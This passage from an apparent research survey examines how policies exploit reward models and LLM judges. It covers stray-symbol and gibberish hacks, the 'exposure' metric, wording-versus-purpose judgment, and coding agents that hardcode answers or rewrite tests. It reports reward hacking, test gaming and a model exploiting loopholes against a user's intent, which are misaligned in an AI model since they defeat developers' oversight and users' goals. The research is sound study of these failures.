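Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for reward models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human labels are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then trained the policy against a small model's score (the proxy score) and used the gold model's scores of the same answers only for measurement.

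At first both scores rose. Then the gold score levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues also tried a simpler method than reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the best. The gold score then followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original policy would write, and α and β are constants for each proxy. Specifically, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1 when d = 2, and falls to 0 at d = 4. The proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. The formula came from data with n up to 1,000, and it held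 in a later experiment with n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall in the gold score.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap to noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus a random error, choosing the answers with the highest proxy scores partly selects for errors that happen to be positive. When the errors vary as much as real quality does, only half of any gain in the proxy score is real. Such noise would slow the gold score's rise but would not make it fall. They attribute the fall mostly to the policy drifting towards answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They thought their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the trends might not hold once policies could.

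Larger proxies and more labels reduced the damage. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how much improvement a given number of labels can support, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 labelled comparisons. The highest gold score they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the idealised version of their formula, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. They selected among sampled answers rather than training a policy, and for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

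These numbers do not carry over directly to a language-model judge, which works from written instructions and has no fixed set of labels to count. Gao and colleagues also left out a second gap, which a judge of purpose is supposed to close. Their gold model stood in for people, but people's labels may not match what those people wanted.

### Rules and models as graders of mathematics

In mathematics, researchers can check a judge's errors against an answer key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) compared programs that match an answer against the key with language models that decide whether the two are equivalent. The answers that the programs accepted were almost always correct. But the three programs tested recognised only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and would reject an angle of 45° where the key gave π/4. The programs rejected more correct answers when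 a stronger model had written them. On general science questions, they recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

Model judges make the opposite error more often. In the MATH-500 comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the judge wrongly accepted 168 of 500 answers and wrongly rejected 81. Both percentages are shares of all 500 answers, whereas the formula for J needs the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of right answers rejected. Reading the percentages as those rates gives a J of 0.50, but the counts put J no higher than about 0.04, however the 500 answers divide between right and wrong. If that judge's errors were random, a policy would learn almost nothing from it.

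Huang, Zeng and colleagues had a program check each answer, then had a judge regrade those the program rejected. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way, with an off-the-shelf judge of 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with the program alone. Training with the judge took about 26% longer.

They then fine-tuned this judge on about 20,000 examples. On a fixed set of answers that the program had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But it was worse as a source of reward. The reward jumped after about 450 training steps, while scores from GPT-4o, which was not used in training, later fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a stray symbol or a long run of meaningless text, which the judge accepted.

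The table gives the policy's scores in percent after training on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of science questions. General-Verifier is another judge that its developers trained to check answers.

| Source of reward | Mathematics, DeepscaleR | Mathematics, Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Program alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
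| Program, then General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Program, then the fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

A judge could add several points or eliminate the benefit of training, and its accuracy on a fixed set did not predict which. The fine-tuned judge had been more accurate than its base model on that set.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues also tried 13 types of worthless answer on a range of judges. Every judge that wrote out its reasoning before the verdict accepted some of them, in the worst case 77.9% of the time. Larger judges usually accepted fewer, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics still accepted 12.0% on average, against 1.2% for a general model of the same size. Judges that gave a verdict without any reasoning almost never accepted one. When one of these judges supplied the second opinion, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score throughout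 training.

The original 1.5-billion-parameter judge also accepted many of the worthless answers, yet the policy never exploited this weakness. Huang, Zeng and colleagues guessed that their policy was not strong enough to find it.

### Which errors a policy finds

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the study behind the experiment with the word "python", found that systematic errors can delay training, stall it or destroy it, depending on the type of error. According to Gupta and Joshi, an error tied to a particular opening word left the policy stuck at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a sound grader. The policy did not exploit a similar error that occurred only half the time. The damage depended on how often the policy produced the trigger at the start and how much extra reward the trigger earned.

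Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned a similar idea into a prediction that a developer can make before training. Training can reinforce a bad answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. For each type of bad answer, which they call a pattern, they define

exposure = responses per step × share of responses that show the pattern × judge's false positive rate for the pattern

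This is the expected number of undeserved rewards the pattern receives per step at the start. Their runs used 256 responses per step, eight for each of 32 problems. The next table applies the formula to three invented patterns.

| Pattern | Share of responses | Judge wrongly accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25% | 100% | 256 × 0.0025 × 1.00 = 0.64 |
| B | 2% | 50% | 256 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 2.56 |
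| C | 5% | 4% | 256 × 0.05 × 0.04 ≈ 0.51 |

Exposure points to B, whereas an audit of the judge alone would flag A and a look at the policy's habits alone would flag C. In the main experiments, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps, and the step at which a pattern took hold was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. The line Lyu and colleagues fitted to their results would put B's takeover at about step 107.

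### Why hard problems matter

The same undeserved reward moves the policy further on some problems than on others, because GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group. With the version of the standard deviation that Lyu and colleagues use, an accepted answer in a group of eight gets the adjustment

√(7 × (1 − q) ÷ (8 × q))

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. Suppose a worthless answer fools the judge on a hard problem and the other seven answers fail. Then q is 1/8 and the worthless answer gets +2.47. On an easy problem, five honest answers might also pass. Then q is 6/8 and the same worthless answer gets only +0.54, no more than each honest one.

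In their experiments, hard problems were those the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy problems were those it had solved five to seven times. An accepted exploit earned an adjustment about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems as on the easy ones. The policy never exploited the judge on the easy problems, even through patterns with exposures as high as 9.4. The two sets came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

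Developers usually use reinforcement learning for tasks the policy cannot yet do well. On this evidence, those are the tasks where a judge's errors do the most harm.

### The experiments on exposure

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems with whole-number answers, using the judge's verdict as the only reward. A hidden program recorded whether each answer was actually correct. They tracked 14 patterns, including stray symbols, gibberish, bare claims to be correct and text written to look like an instruction to the grader.

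Without intervention, the policy wrote such answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given about one undeserved reward every 36 steps. The researchers therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with worthless ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three versions of the policy to separate how often the policy wrote a pattern from how readily a judge accepted it.

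The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four of them graded both hard and easy problems for all three versions of the policy (24 runs), and the other three graded only hard problems (9 runs). The remaining three runs were controls with nothing planted. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when, at two checks in a row, the share of the policy's test answers that were wrong in that way and accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points.

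The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false positive rate in 6 of these runs, and was the one the policy used most at the start in 2. In 5 runs it was neither, like pattern B. The false positive rate was better at predicting whether the policy would exploit a pattern at all than which it would exploit first. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, exploited patterns ranked above unexploited ones 94% of the time by false positive rate and 97% by exposure.

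A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. Two of the judges were the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the earlier mathematics study and its fine-tuned version. On the policy's ordinary answers, the fine-tuned judge was more accurate, at 0.979 against 0.933, averaged over right and wrong answers. Yet on hard problems the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. Ordinary answers contain almost none of these patterns, so an accuracy test barely reflects the difference. The difference may also explain why the policy in the earlier study did not exploit the original judge.

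Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions before ten further runs. In four of these, a rule blocked one pattern, as a developer might do after discovering a loophole. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern to take hold in three of the four. Blocking the pattern that had taken hold in an earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps. In the other six runs, they planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that exposure gave a different prediction from either the false positive rate or the policy's habits. Exposure predicted the correct pattern in all six, and the pattern took hold within the predicted range of steps each time.

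The formula covers only the first loophole. Once most answers in a group show the same pattern, a second pattern spreads if the judge accepts it more often than the first. In three runs with two planted patterns, the second had replaced the first by step 300, although the second's exposure before training was below 1.5.

### Replies and limits

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one small policy, on short mathematical answers, for 300 steps. In the main runs, planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would tolerate in real data. In the control runs, the policy did not exploit any loophole. The experiments are good evidence of which loophole a policy takes when several are available, but only weak evidence of how often it would find one on its own.

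Newer judges also had fewer loopholes. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one of the 14 patterns on 84.7% of problems and none of the others on more than 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no pattern on more than 1.5%. Exposure would have been so low that Lyu and colleagues did not train against it. Even xVerify, which has 0.5 billion parameters and writes no reasoning, accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it.

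Someone who regards every judge as a proxy can answer that one flaw is enough. If 1.2% of a policy's responses contained the pattern that Qwen3.6 accepts, the exposure would be 2.6, above the level at which patterns took hold. Patching flaws one by one helps only partly. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers fine-tuned on the worthless answers a search had uncovered. False positives during training fell from 655 to 42 on average, and the policy no longer collapsed, but a fresh search found answers that the hardened judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Adding more judges may not help much either, since their errors overlap. In one study that the survey cites, nine leading judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

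Regular correction by a trusted grader is another possible defence. In their experiments with deliberately planted errors, Gupta and Joshi report that using such a grader at every tenth step delayed learning where it would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing collapse required the trusted grader at every second step, and the policy still kept producing the trigger. A developer whose trusted grader could score half of all training steps would have little need for the judge.

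Fixed checks are proxies too. The visible tests for the C compiler accepted a table of stored outputs almost every time, so the trick was rewarded about as often as the agent tried it. So a judge being a proxy is no reason to prefer tests. It is more useful to compare the errors each grader makes and how easily the policy can trigger them. On short mathematical answers this comparison favours programs, which mostly err by rejecting correct ones. Even those errors can shape the policy. Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker was rejecting answers in English.

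The judges in these experiments compared a short answer with a known one. A judge of task intent reads a long record of an agent's work without an answer key, and it may be fooled by a plausible explanation instead of a stray symbol. Training runs with rubric judges, and with judges that penalise test gaming, come closer to these conditions. Calculating exposure also requires a list of bad patterns and a way to recognise them. Gibberish is easy to recognise, but it is harder to tell whether a program that stores the expected answers under a comment about caching is cheating, and the developer wanted a judge to make that decision.

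## Whether models can tell a rule's purpose from its text

A judge can tell whether a stored table of answers is cheating only if it considers the task's purpose. Supporters of purposive judges assume that language models can do this before any policy starts training against them. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested this assumption by giving models short stories about rules like those they give to people.

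The fullest test is a paper by Nunes and colleagues, whose August 2026 version covers five experiments and 13 models. The first experiment used four rules: no dogs in a restaurant, no vehicles in a park, no shoes in an apartment and no shooting wild animals. Each story stated the rule's purpose. Each rule had four incidents, one for each combination of breaking or respecting its wording and defeating or respecting its purpose, like the dogs and the monkey described earlier. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the person in the story "broke the rule".

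These stories were already online, so the models' training data might have included them and people's reactions to them. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote a matching set that was not online until after the models' training data ended. A well-behaved service dog replaced the guide dog, and a squawking parrot replaced the monkey. They collected ratings from 115 people and from 240 separate runs of each of four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B. The table gives the number of points each kind of violation added to the rating.

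| Violation and respondent | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| Wording broken, people | 3.08 | 2.78 |
| Wording broken, range of the four models | 3.1 to 4.2 | 2.6 to 3.5 |
| Purpose defeated, range of the four models | 1.7 to 2.6 | 2.4 to 3.2 |

Both kinds of violation raised every model's ratings, including on stories it could not have memorised. Nunes and colleagues had predicted the same results for both sets of stories, but they stress that people and all four models gave the wording slightly less weight in the new set. The effect of purpose on the new stories is better evidence that the models had not just memorised answers, because the shift among people was only 0.3 points, was only just statistically significant, and explained less than 0.1% of the variation in their ratings.

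### When wording and purpose conflict

Half of the incidents are easy, because wording and purpose give the same verdict. A purposive judge has to get the other half right, and the two effects show how a respondent handled those. When every combination appears equally often, the easy cases cancel out, which leaves

rating of the guide dog − rating of the monkey = effect of wording − effect of purpose

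A respondent who judged only by the rule's purpose would rate the monkey as the worse violation, so the difference would be negative. On the published stories, the difference was positive for all four models, because the smallest effect of wording was larger than the largest effect of purpose. On the new stories, the ranges of the two effects overlap, so the difference may have been close to zero for some models.

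The second experiment gives more direct evidence. In earlier research, people who had to answer within four seconds relied more on a rule's purpose, and people who had to wait 15 seconds relied more on its wording. Among the hurried people, the share who said the person broke the rule rose 48 points when the wording was broken and 39 points when the purpose was defeated. Among those who waited, it rose 66 and 24 points. By the formula above, hurried people condemned cases like the guide dog 9 points more often than cases like the monkey. For those who waited, the gap was about 41 points.

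Nunes and colleagues gave the same four models reminders about these time limits. The reminders could not affect how long a model took, because each answer was a single token, the unit of text in which a model writes. GPT-4o and Llama gave the same answers with or without the reminders, but Gemini and Claude changed some of theirs. The table shows how often Gemini and Claude answered that the person broke the rule, next to what a judge using only one standard would answer.

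| Respondent | Only the wording broken | Only the purpose defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, told it has 4 seconds | 89% | 18% |
| Claude 3 Opus, told to reflect | 98% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, told it has 4 seconds | 54% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, told to reflect | 70% | 49% |
| Judge that uses only the purpose | 0% | 100% |
| Judge that uses only the wording | 100% | 0% |

Claude's answers were close to those of a strict textualist, and Gemini's were a compromise. Nunes and colleagues measured how closely models resemble ordinary people, who also give the wording a lot of weight, so a model can match people well and still turn away the guide dog.

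The question may have encouraged this. Someone might agree that the guide dog's owner "broke the rule" and still think the restaurant should make an exception. A training judge could be asked a different question, such as whether the visit caused the trouble the rule was meant to prevent. Nunes and colleagues did not ask that, so their figures may understate how well a model would judge by purpose if told to.

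The kind of rule also affects how models read it. Among the company principles that He and colleagues tested, models uniformly gave a broad reading to one about minimising existential risks to humanity, but most gave a narrow reading to one against toxicity, racism and sexism. A principle about humanity has far fewer definite words to enforce than a ban on dogs.

### Prompts, time limits and reasoning

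Nunes and colleagues then tested whether the results held across four smaller and newer models (Qwen 3, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash), four system prompts, and both directions of the rating scale. Breaking a rule's wording and defeating its purpose each raised the ratings under every prompt, with both scales and in both sets of stories. The estimated effects were 1.75 to 2.72 for wording and 0.8 to 1.19 for purpose, so wording still had the larger effect.

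They also compared the model's average rating of each incident with people's average rating. The correlation was 0.775 in the worst combination of model, prompt and scale, and the median was about 0.91. These figures are high partly because half of the incidents are easy. A model that agreed with people on every easy case but was erratic on the guide dogs and monkeys could still have a fairly high correlation.

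Among the smaller models, the time reminders shifted Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash in the same direction as people, which suggests that they had memorised some of the published pattern. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 shifted the opposite way, giving purpose more weight when told to wait. These shifts depended much more on the wording of the prompt than the basic effects of text and purpose did.

The last experiment varied how much reasoning a model writes before answering. Five models released by early July 2026 answered at low, medium and high effort. The extra reasoning made no detectable difference for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The open model GPT-OSS was less likely to find violations at medium and high effort than at low effort. For Claude Sonnet 5, breaking the rule's wording raised the share of "broke the rule" answers by 79 percentage points at low effort and 69 at high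 effort. Nunes and colleagues describe the changes in these two models as a trend towards purpose.

Even at high effort, however, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a rule's text more weight than its purpose. The two effects together cannot exceed 100 points, so defeating the purpose can have added at most about 31. By the formula, the model still condemned the guide-dog cases at least 38 points more often than the monkey cases. Nunes and colleagues also read a small sample of the models' written reasoning, which tended to rely on the wording even when only the purpose had been defeated and seldom included what the rule was for.

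Models' ratings also varied less than people's, even though Nunes and colleagues had adjusted each model's randomness setting to match the spread of human answers as closely as possible. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of ratings for the same incident averaged 1.16 among people, 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.57 for GPT-4o. On some incidents, a model gave the same answer every time. This consistency hides disputed cases. A developer who ran one judge six times and counted the votes could get six identical verdicts on a case that would split a panel of people. If that verdict is wrong, the error is systematic, and a policy can learn to exploit it.

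### Verdicts that change with the question

Other experiments found verdicts far less stable than these. They were prompted by an American insurance case in which a federal judge asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Some lawyers hope to use models to find a word's ordinary meaning, the meaning typical speakers would give it, because the models have learned from so much ordinary writing.

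Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this on 138 invented insurance disputes, each of which about 30 people had already judged. In one, a car accident damages a driver's GPS device, and the dispute is over whether the device is an "accessory" that the policy covers. They put each dispute to 15 models in nine forms, keeping the facts and the policy the same. Some forms asked whether the driver was covered, yes or no. Others reversed the order of the options, asked whether the driver was *not* covered, or asked whether the model disagreed with a statement about the cover.

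Models gave the same verdict in all nine forms of the question in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. In the simplest yes-or-no form, three models each gave the same answer to all 138 disputes. Some forms are hard for people too, particularly the one that asks whether you disagree that someone is not covered. But even without the four forms that most often produced an odd answer, models were unanimous on only 33% of the disputes.

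GPT-4 was the steadiest model, giving the same verdict in at least eight of the nine forms on 68 of the 138 disputes. Its answers to the yes-or-no form also matched people's best, with its probabilities accounting for 60% of the variation in how many people thought the person was covered (R² = 0.60). With the most favourable cut-off, it predicted the majority's verdict 83% of the time, against 61% for always answering "covered". In one dispute, a bathtub full of paint cracked and ruined the walls, and the policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water. GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17% of people thought the damage was covered.

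The choice of models limits this result. Fourteen of the 15 were open models of up to 70 billion parameters with little or no training beyond learning to predict text and follow instructions. Purushothama and colleagues chose these to test the claim that exposure to vast amounts of text is enough. GPT-4 was the only commercial product, and they tested no reasoning models. Nunes and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider. According to its title, reasoning models are more robust but can diverge from human consensus. *Traditional and Computational Canons*, a law journal article, compared leading commercial models with judges who had relied on dictionaries and traditional rules of interpretation in real cases. The models predicted how people would understand the disputed words about as well as the judges did.

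The best match in the insurance study had an R² of 0.60, or a correlation of about 0.77, which is about as close as the worst match in the rating experiment with the smaller models. When those models gave yes-or-no answers with the time reminders, their correlations with people ranged from 0.56 to 0.94. The median was 0.78, about the same as the best match in the insurance study. Part of the difference is probably due to the newer models, and part to the material, since real insurance terms have more borderline cases than a ban on dogs. Nunes and colleagues also averaged over hundreds of answers, which hides how often a single verdict flips, whereas the insurance study counted the flips. Training depends on individual verdicts, so the count of flips is more relevant to a developer.

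Questions about ordinary meaning also test how a model reads a rule's text. Asking whether a GPS device is an "accessory" doesn't test whether the model understands what the insurance is for. The instability of models' answers would still matter for a judge that looks to purpose, because a developer who reworded the judge's question might unintentionally change the reward for identical work.

### Recognising a loophole

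Someone who uses a loophole obeys the words of a request while defeating its purpose. Murthy and colleagues first compared how people and models judge loopholes in 2023, asking both to rate how much trouble a person would be in for using one and how upset the other party would be. Models did about as well as people at telling a loophole from an outright refusal to comply.

Later work gave models a reason to use the loophole themselves. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) includes an experiment in which a model had instructions to keep as many gold rings as possible but also to comply with the user, who asked for "some" of them. When asked separately whether the user wanted one ring or more than one, every model except the smallest answered correctly every time. Yet Llama 3.1 70B gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials,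 even when it had 10,000. The model could identify the user's meaning but often did not act on it. This is encouraging for the use of models as judges, since a judge has no such incentive to exploit the loophole. It is less encouraging about the policy, which may be just as able to find the gap between the words and the meaning and earns reward for using it.

A second experiment used rules that can be read in two ways. A tax law might set a rate of 30% for anyone who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity", and 10% for everyone else. An unmarried New Yorker who has given to charity owes 30% if the donation alone is enough, and 10% if living in Texas is also required. Choi and colleagues paired each law with a copy in which the rates were swapped. A model that always read the sentence the same way would pay the higher rate half the time, while one that always chose the reading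 that lowered its tax would never pay it. The larger models chose the lower rate more than half the time, though none came close to choosing it every time.

Here the models did much worse at identifying what the other side wanted. In a card game with rules of the same form, the large models correctly answered that an opponent would want them to score fewer points. But when asked whether the government would prefer them to pay more tax or less, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the expected answer, more, only 38% to 39% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B gave it 7% of the time and Qwen 2.5 72B 4%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. All five could understand the sentences themselves, since they applied the rule correctly at least 91% of the time on laws with only one possible result.

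The models' written reasoning often turned to economics, for instance the idea that high tax rates can discourage work and so raise less money. A government might agree with that argument, so the expected answer is debatable. But the law did not state its purpose, and the models supplied one from general knowledge that had little to do with the text. A judge that did the same with a programming task might decide that the user would have preferred a simpler feature, and reward the agent for leaving out half of the one requested.

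### Formalist judges

If models tend to enforce wording, they might also decide legal cases more rigidly than human judges do. Legal scholars call this rigid approach formalism. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) describes the central question as how far existing rules and their wording bind a judge. Whether judges are formalists is a separate question from whether they should be.

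Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The case was an appeal in an international war crimes trial, and the versions varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The judges were influenced by sympathy but not by precedent, while the opposite was true of GPT-4o and of law students who had taken part in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried a range of prompts but could not make the model behave more like the judges, and they concluded that it was a formalist.

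In a lecture in April 2026, Posner described a further experiment, in which the task was to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Posner thought the models' strict rule-following might be a weakness, since law students are formalists too and few people would want them as judges. He also made a point raised at the Cambridge workshop, that published opinions teach models only the "official story" of law.

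Neither experiment tested whether models judge by a rule's purpose. A defendant's likeability has no bearing on the purpose of the law on war crimes, so a good purposivist judge would ignore it, as a textualist would. Indifference to sympathy is an advantage in a judge that supplies reward, because a policy could otherwise learn to gain reward by pleading for sympathy. The experiments would be relevant to purposive judging only if the rule's wording and purpose had pointed to different verdicts, as they do in the guide dog example.

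It is also too early to call models formalists in general. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in controversial American criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. The defendants' statements varied in how emotional they were, and some jurors were told to hold particular political views. Emotional appeals sometimes made verdicts harsher, and the assigned ideology strongly affected their severity. Wu asked models to imitate jurors, whereas Posner and Saran asked for a legal decision, so the role in the prompt may explain much of the difference in results. A developer who describes a judge's character in its instructions may be changing its verdicts too.

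### From short stories to agent transcripts

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that models respond to more than wording. Telling a judge what a task is for will probably shift its verdicts in the right direction. However, the experiments do not show that the purpose will prevail when it conflicts with the wording, and it usually did not in the two models with published figures for such cases.

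The stories are also much easier than a training judge's work, because each is only a few sentences long and one of those sentences explains why the rule exists. Software tasks often describe a fault without explaining who needs it fixed or what would count as a satisfactory repair, and the tax experiment suggests that models can go wrong when they have to supply the purpose themselves. Long transcripts also make the relevant facts harder to find. The restaurant story states that the monkey is badly behaved, but a judge reading a transcript has to notice for itself that a program returns an empty list for n = 50. It could understand that the function should work for every number and still miss the line that makes it fail.

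The stories also have a neutral narrator, so the reader can take it as fact that the guide dog is well trained. In an agent's transcript, the policy writes most of the account, including the claim in a comment that a table of answers is there for speed, and the judge has to work out whether that claim is true.

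## Whether judges catch gaming that tests miss

Programming tasks show how well judges can look past the policy's own account of its work, because tests and a judge can grade the same program and people can then check which grade was right.

### Judges and hidden tests on contest problems

Gabor and colleagues designed EvilGenie for this comparison. For each of its 154 contest problems, an agent works for up to ten minutes in a folder that holds the problem statement, a solution template, the visible tests and the script that runs them. The agent can change any of these files, so it can write the expected answers into its program or rewrite the tests. To detect hacking, Gabor and colleagues used hidden tests, an automatic check for edits to the test files, and a judge that received only the problem statement and the final program. People then reviewed 27 suspicious cases.

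The table shows the errors of four judges on 308 submissions. Two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, each made one submission per problem. Separate columns cover the nine problems with faulty tests.

| Judge | Sound tests: honest work flagged | Sound tests: hacks missed | Faulty tests: honest work flagged | Faulty tests: hacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
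| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 missed no known hack and wrongly flagged one honest program, mistaking its adjustable parameter for a shortcut. This is a good record, but the sample is small. The submissions contained 12 hacks, and the rates that Gabor and colleagues report imply that only about four were on problems with sound tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four on those problems, probably all of them. People also checked only some of the programs that no method had flagged, so the figures could omit hacks that every method missed.

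The hidden tests produced more errors. Across all three agents in the study (the third was Google's Gemini CLI), 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest programs, of which three were too slow and one didn't handle an unusual input. Hidden tests also missed some shortcuts. On problems with sound tests, Claude Code wrote about 30 heuristic solutions. Six passed the visible tests, and three of those also passed the hidden tests.

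Hidden tests were better than the judge at catching outright cheating. On problems with sound tests, no program with hardcoded answers passed them. A developer who worries only about hardcoding could get most of the protection from hidden tests at lower cost. The judge is better at recognising heuristics and at not penalising honest solutions that fail one unusual case.

Both of GPT-5's misses came from the same problem, which had an incorrect test. The judge had not seen the tests, so it may have mistaken a program written to pass the incorrect one for an honest error. Gabor and colleagues call the case debatable and say that their instructions to the judge did not anticipate it. A tool such as SpecGuard, which checks for contradictions between a task's description and its tests, might have removed the problem before any agent attempted it.

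### Larger code bases and subtler hacks

Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do better on contest problems than on large software projects. A contest problem has a complete statement and a short, single-file solution, so the judge can compare the whole program with the whole task. A repair to an existing project may touch several files, and whether an odd special case is legitimate may depend on code the judge has not read or on an unwritten requirement. Gabor and colleagues cite *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark whose tests contradict the task, so any agent that passes must have cheated. Judges did much worse there on repairs to real projects than on contest problems.

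They also compare their figures with those of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which used a judge on longer and more varied tasks. Both judges missed 16.7% of hacks, but METR's wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs, compared with about 1% for their own judge. The difference matters when hacking is rare, and METR found it in 2.3% of GPT-5's runs. In 1,000 such runs, METR's judge would catch about 19 of the 23 runs with hacks and wrongly flag about 45 of the 977 honest ones, so about 70% of the penalties would fall on honest work.

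*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces a harder test called TRACE. It has 517 records of an agent and a user working on software, averaging about 26 messages each. Of these, 249 contain no hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records from a list of 54 kinds of hack, and three software engineers checked them, accepting about 81%. The hacks range from rewriting tests to raising a time limit when the user had asked for faster code.

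The best judge, GPT-5.2, reached a macro F1 score of 63%. The paper calls this figure a "detection rate", and its introduction describes it as the share of hacks detected, which doesn't match the paper's own definition. An F1 score for spotting hacks combines the share of hacks a judge catches with the share of its accusations that are correct. Macro F1 averages that score with the equivalent score for recognising honest work. On TRACE as a whole, a judge that never accused honest work would reach 63% by catching only about 35% of the hacks, and a coin toss would score about 50%.

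GPT-5.2 scored 63% when it saw several records together, but 45% when it judged them one at a time, which is worse than a coin toss. A judge can score that low by rarely accusing anyone, as Claude Opus 4.5 did. All its accusations were right, but it missed most hacks. A reward based on such a judge would seldom penalize honest work, but it would not penalize most gaming either.

The gain is relevant to GRPO, since a judge could read each group of answers together. But the judges also did better as the share of honest records in a group rose from 25% to 90%. During training, that share may instead fall as a rewarded hack spreads through the group.

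Deshpande and colleagues also measured whether judges could name the kind of hack. The match rate was between 0.6 and 0.95 on mechanical hacks, such as editing or targeting tests, but 0.4 or lower on hacks that depend on context and intent, such as exploiting leaked information or misusing a tool. Judges sometimes cleared a hack because the user in the record had accepted the result, even when the user had not noticed the hack. They were therefore weakest on the hacks where a judge of purpose would be most useful, although the engineers who reviewed the records could recognise these hacks.

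Combining several judges would recover little of this, because three of the best agreed with one another 90.9% of the time.

A later system, *hacktrace* (2026), gives its judge, GPT-5.4, much more information: the problem, the test file before and after the agent's work, the final program and the test results. A program also compares the two versions of the test file and reports whether the agent weakened any tests. A check on 107,035 earlier runs gave 95.9% agreement on which ones were genuine cheating, and no batch fell below 91.5%. This agreement is evidence that the labels are consistent, but it doesn't establish that they are correct.

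At first, *hacktrace* sent the judge only runs that had passed or changed the visible tests. It later sent the rest, and the judge found 8,413 more cases of cheating. A count of how often agents try to cheat therefore cannot be limited to successful runs. The omission matters less for setting rewards, because cheating that fails the tests earns little or nothing anyway.

### A judge as a penalty on top of tests

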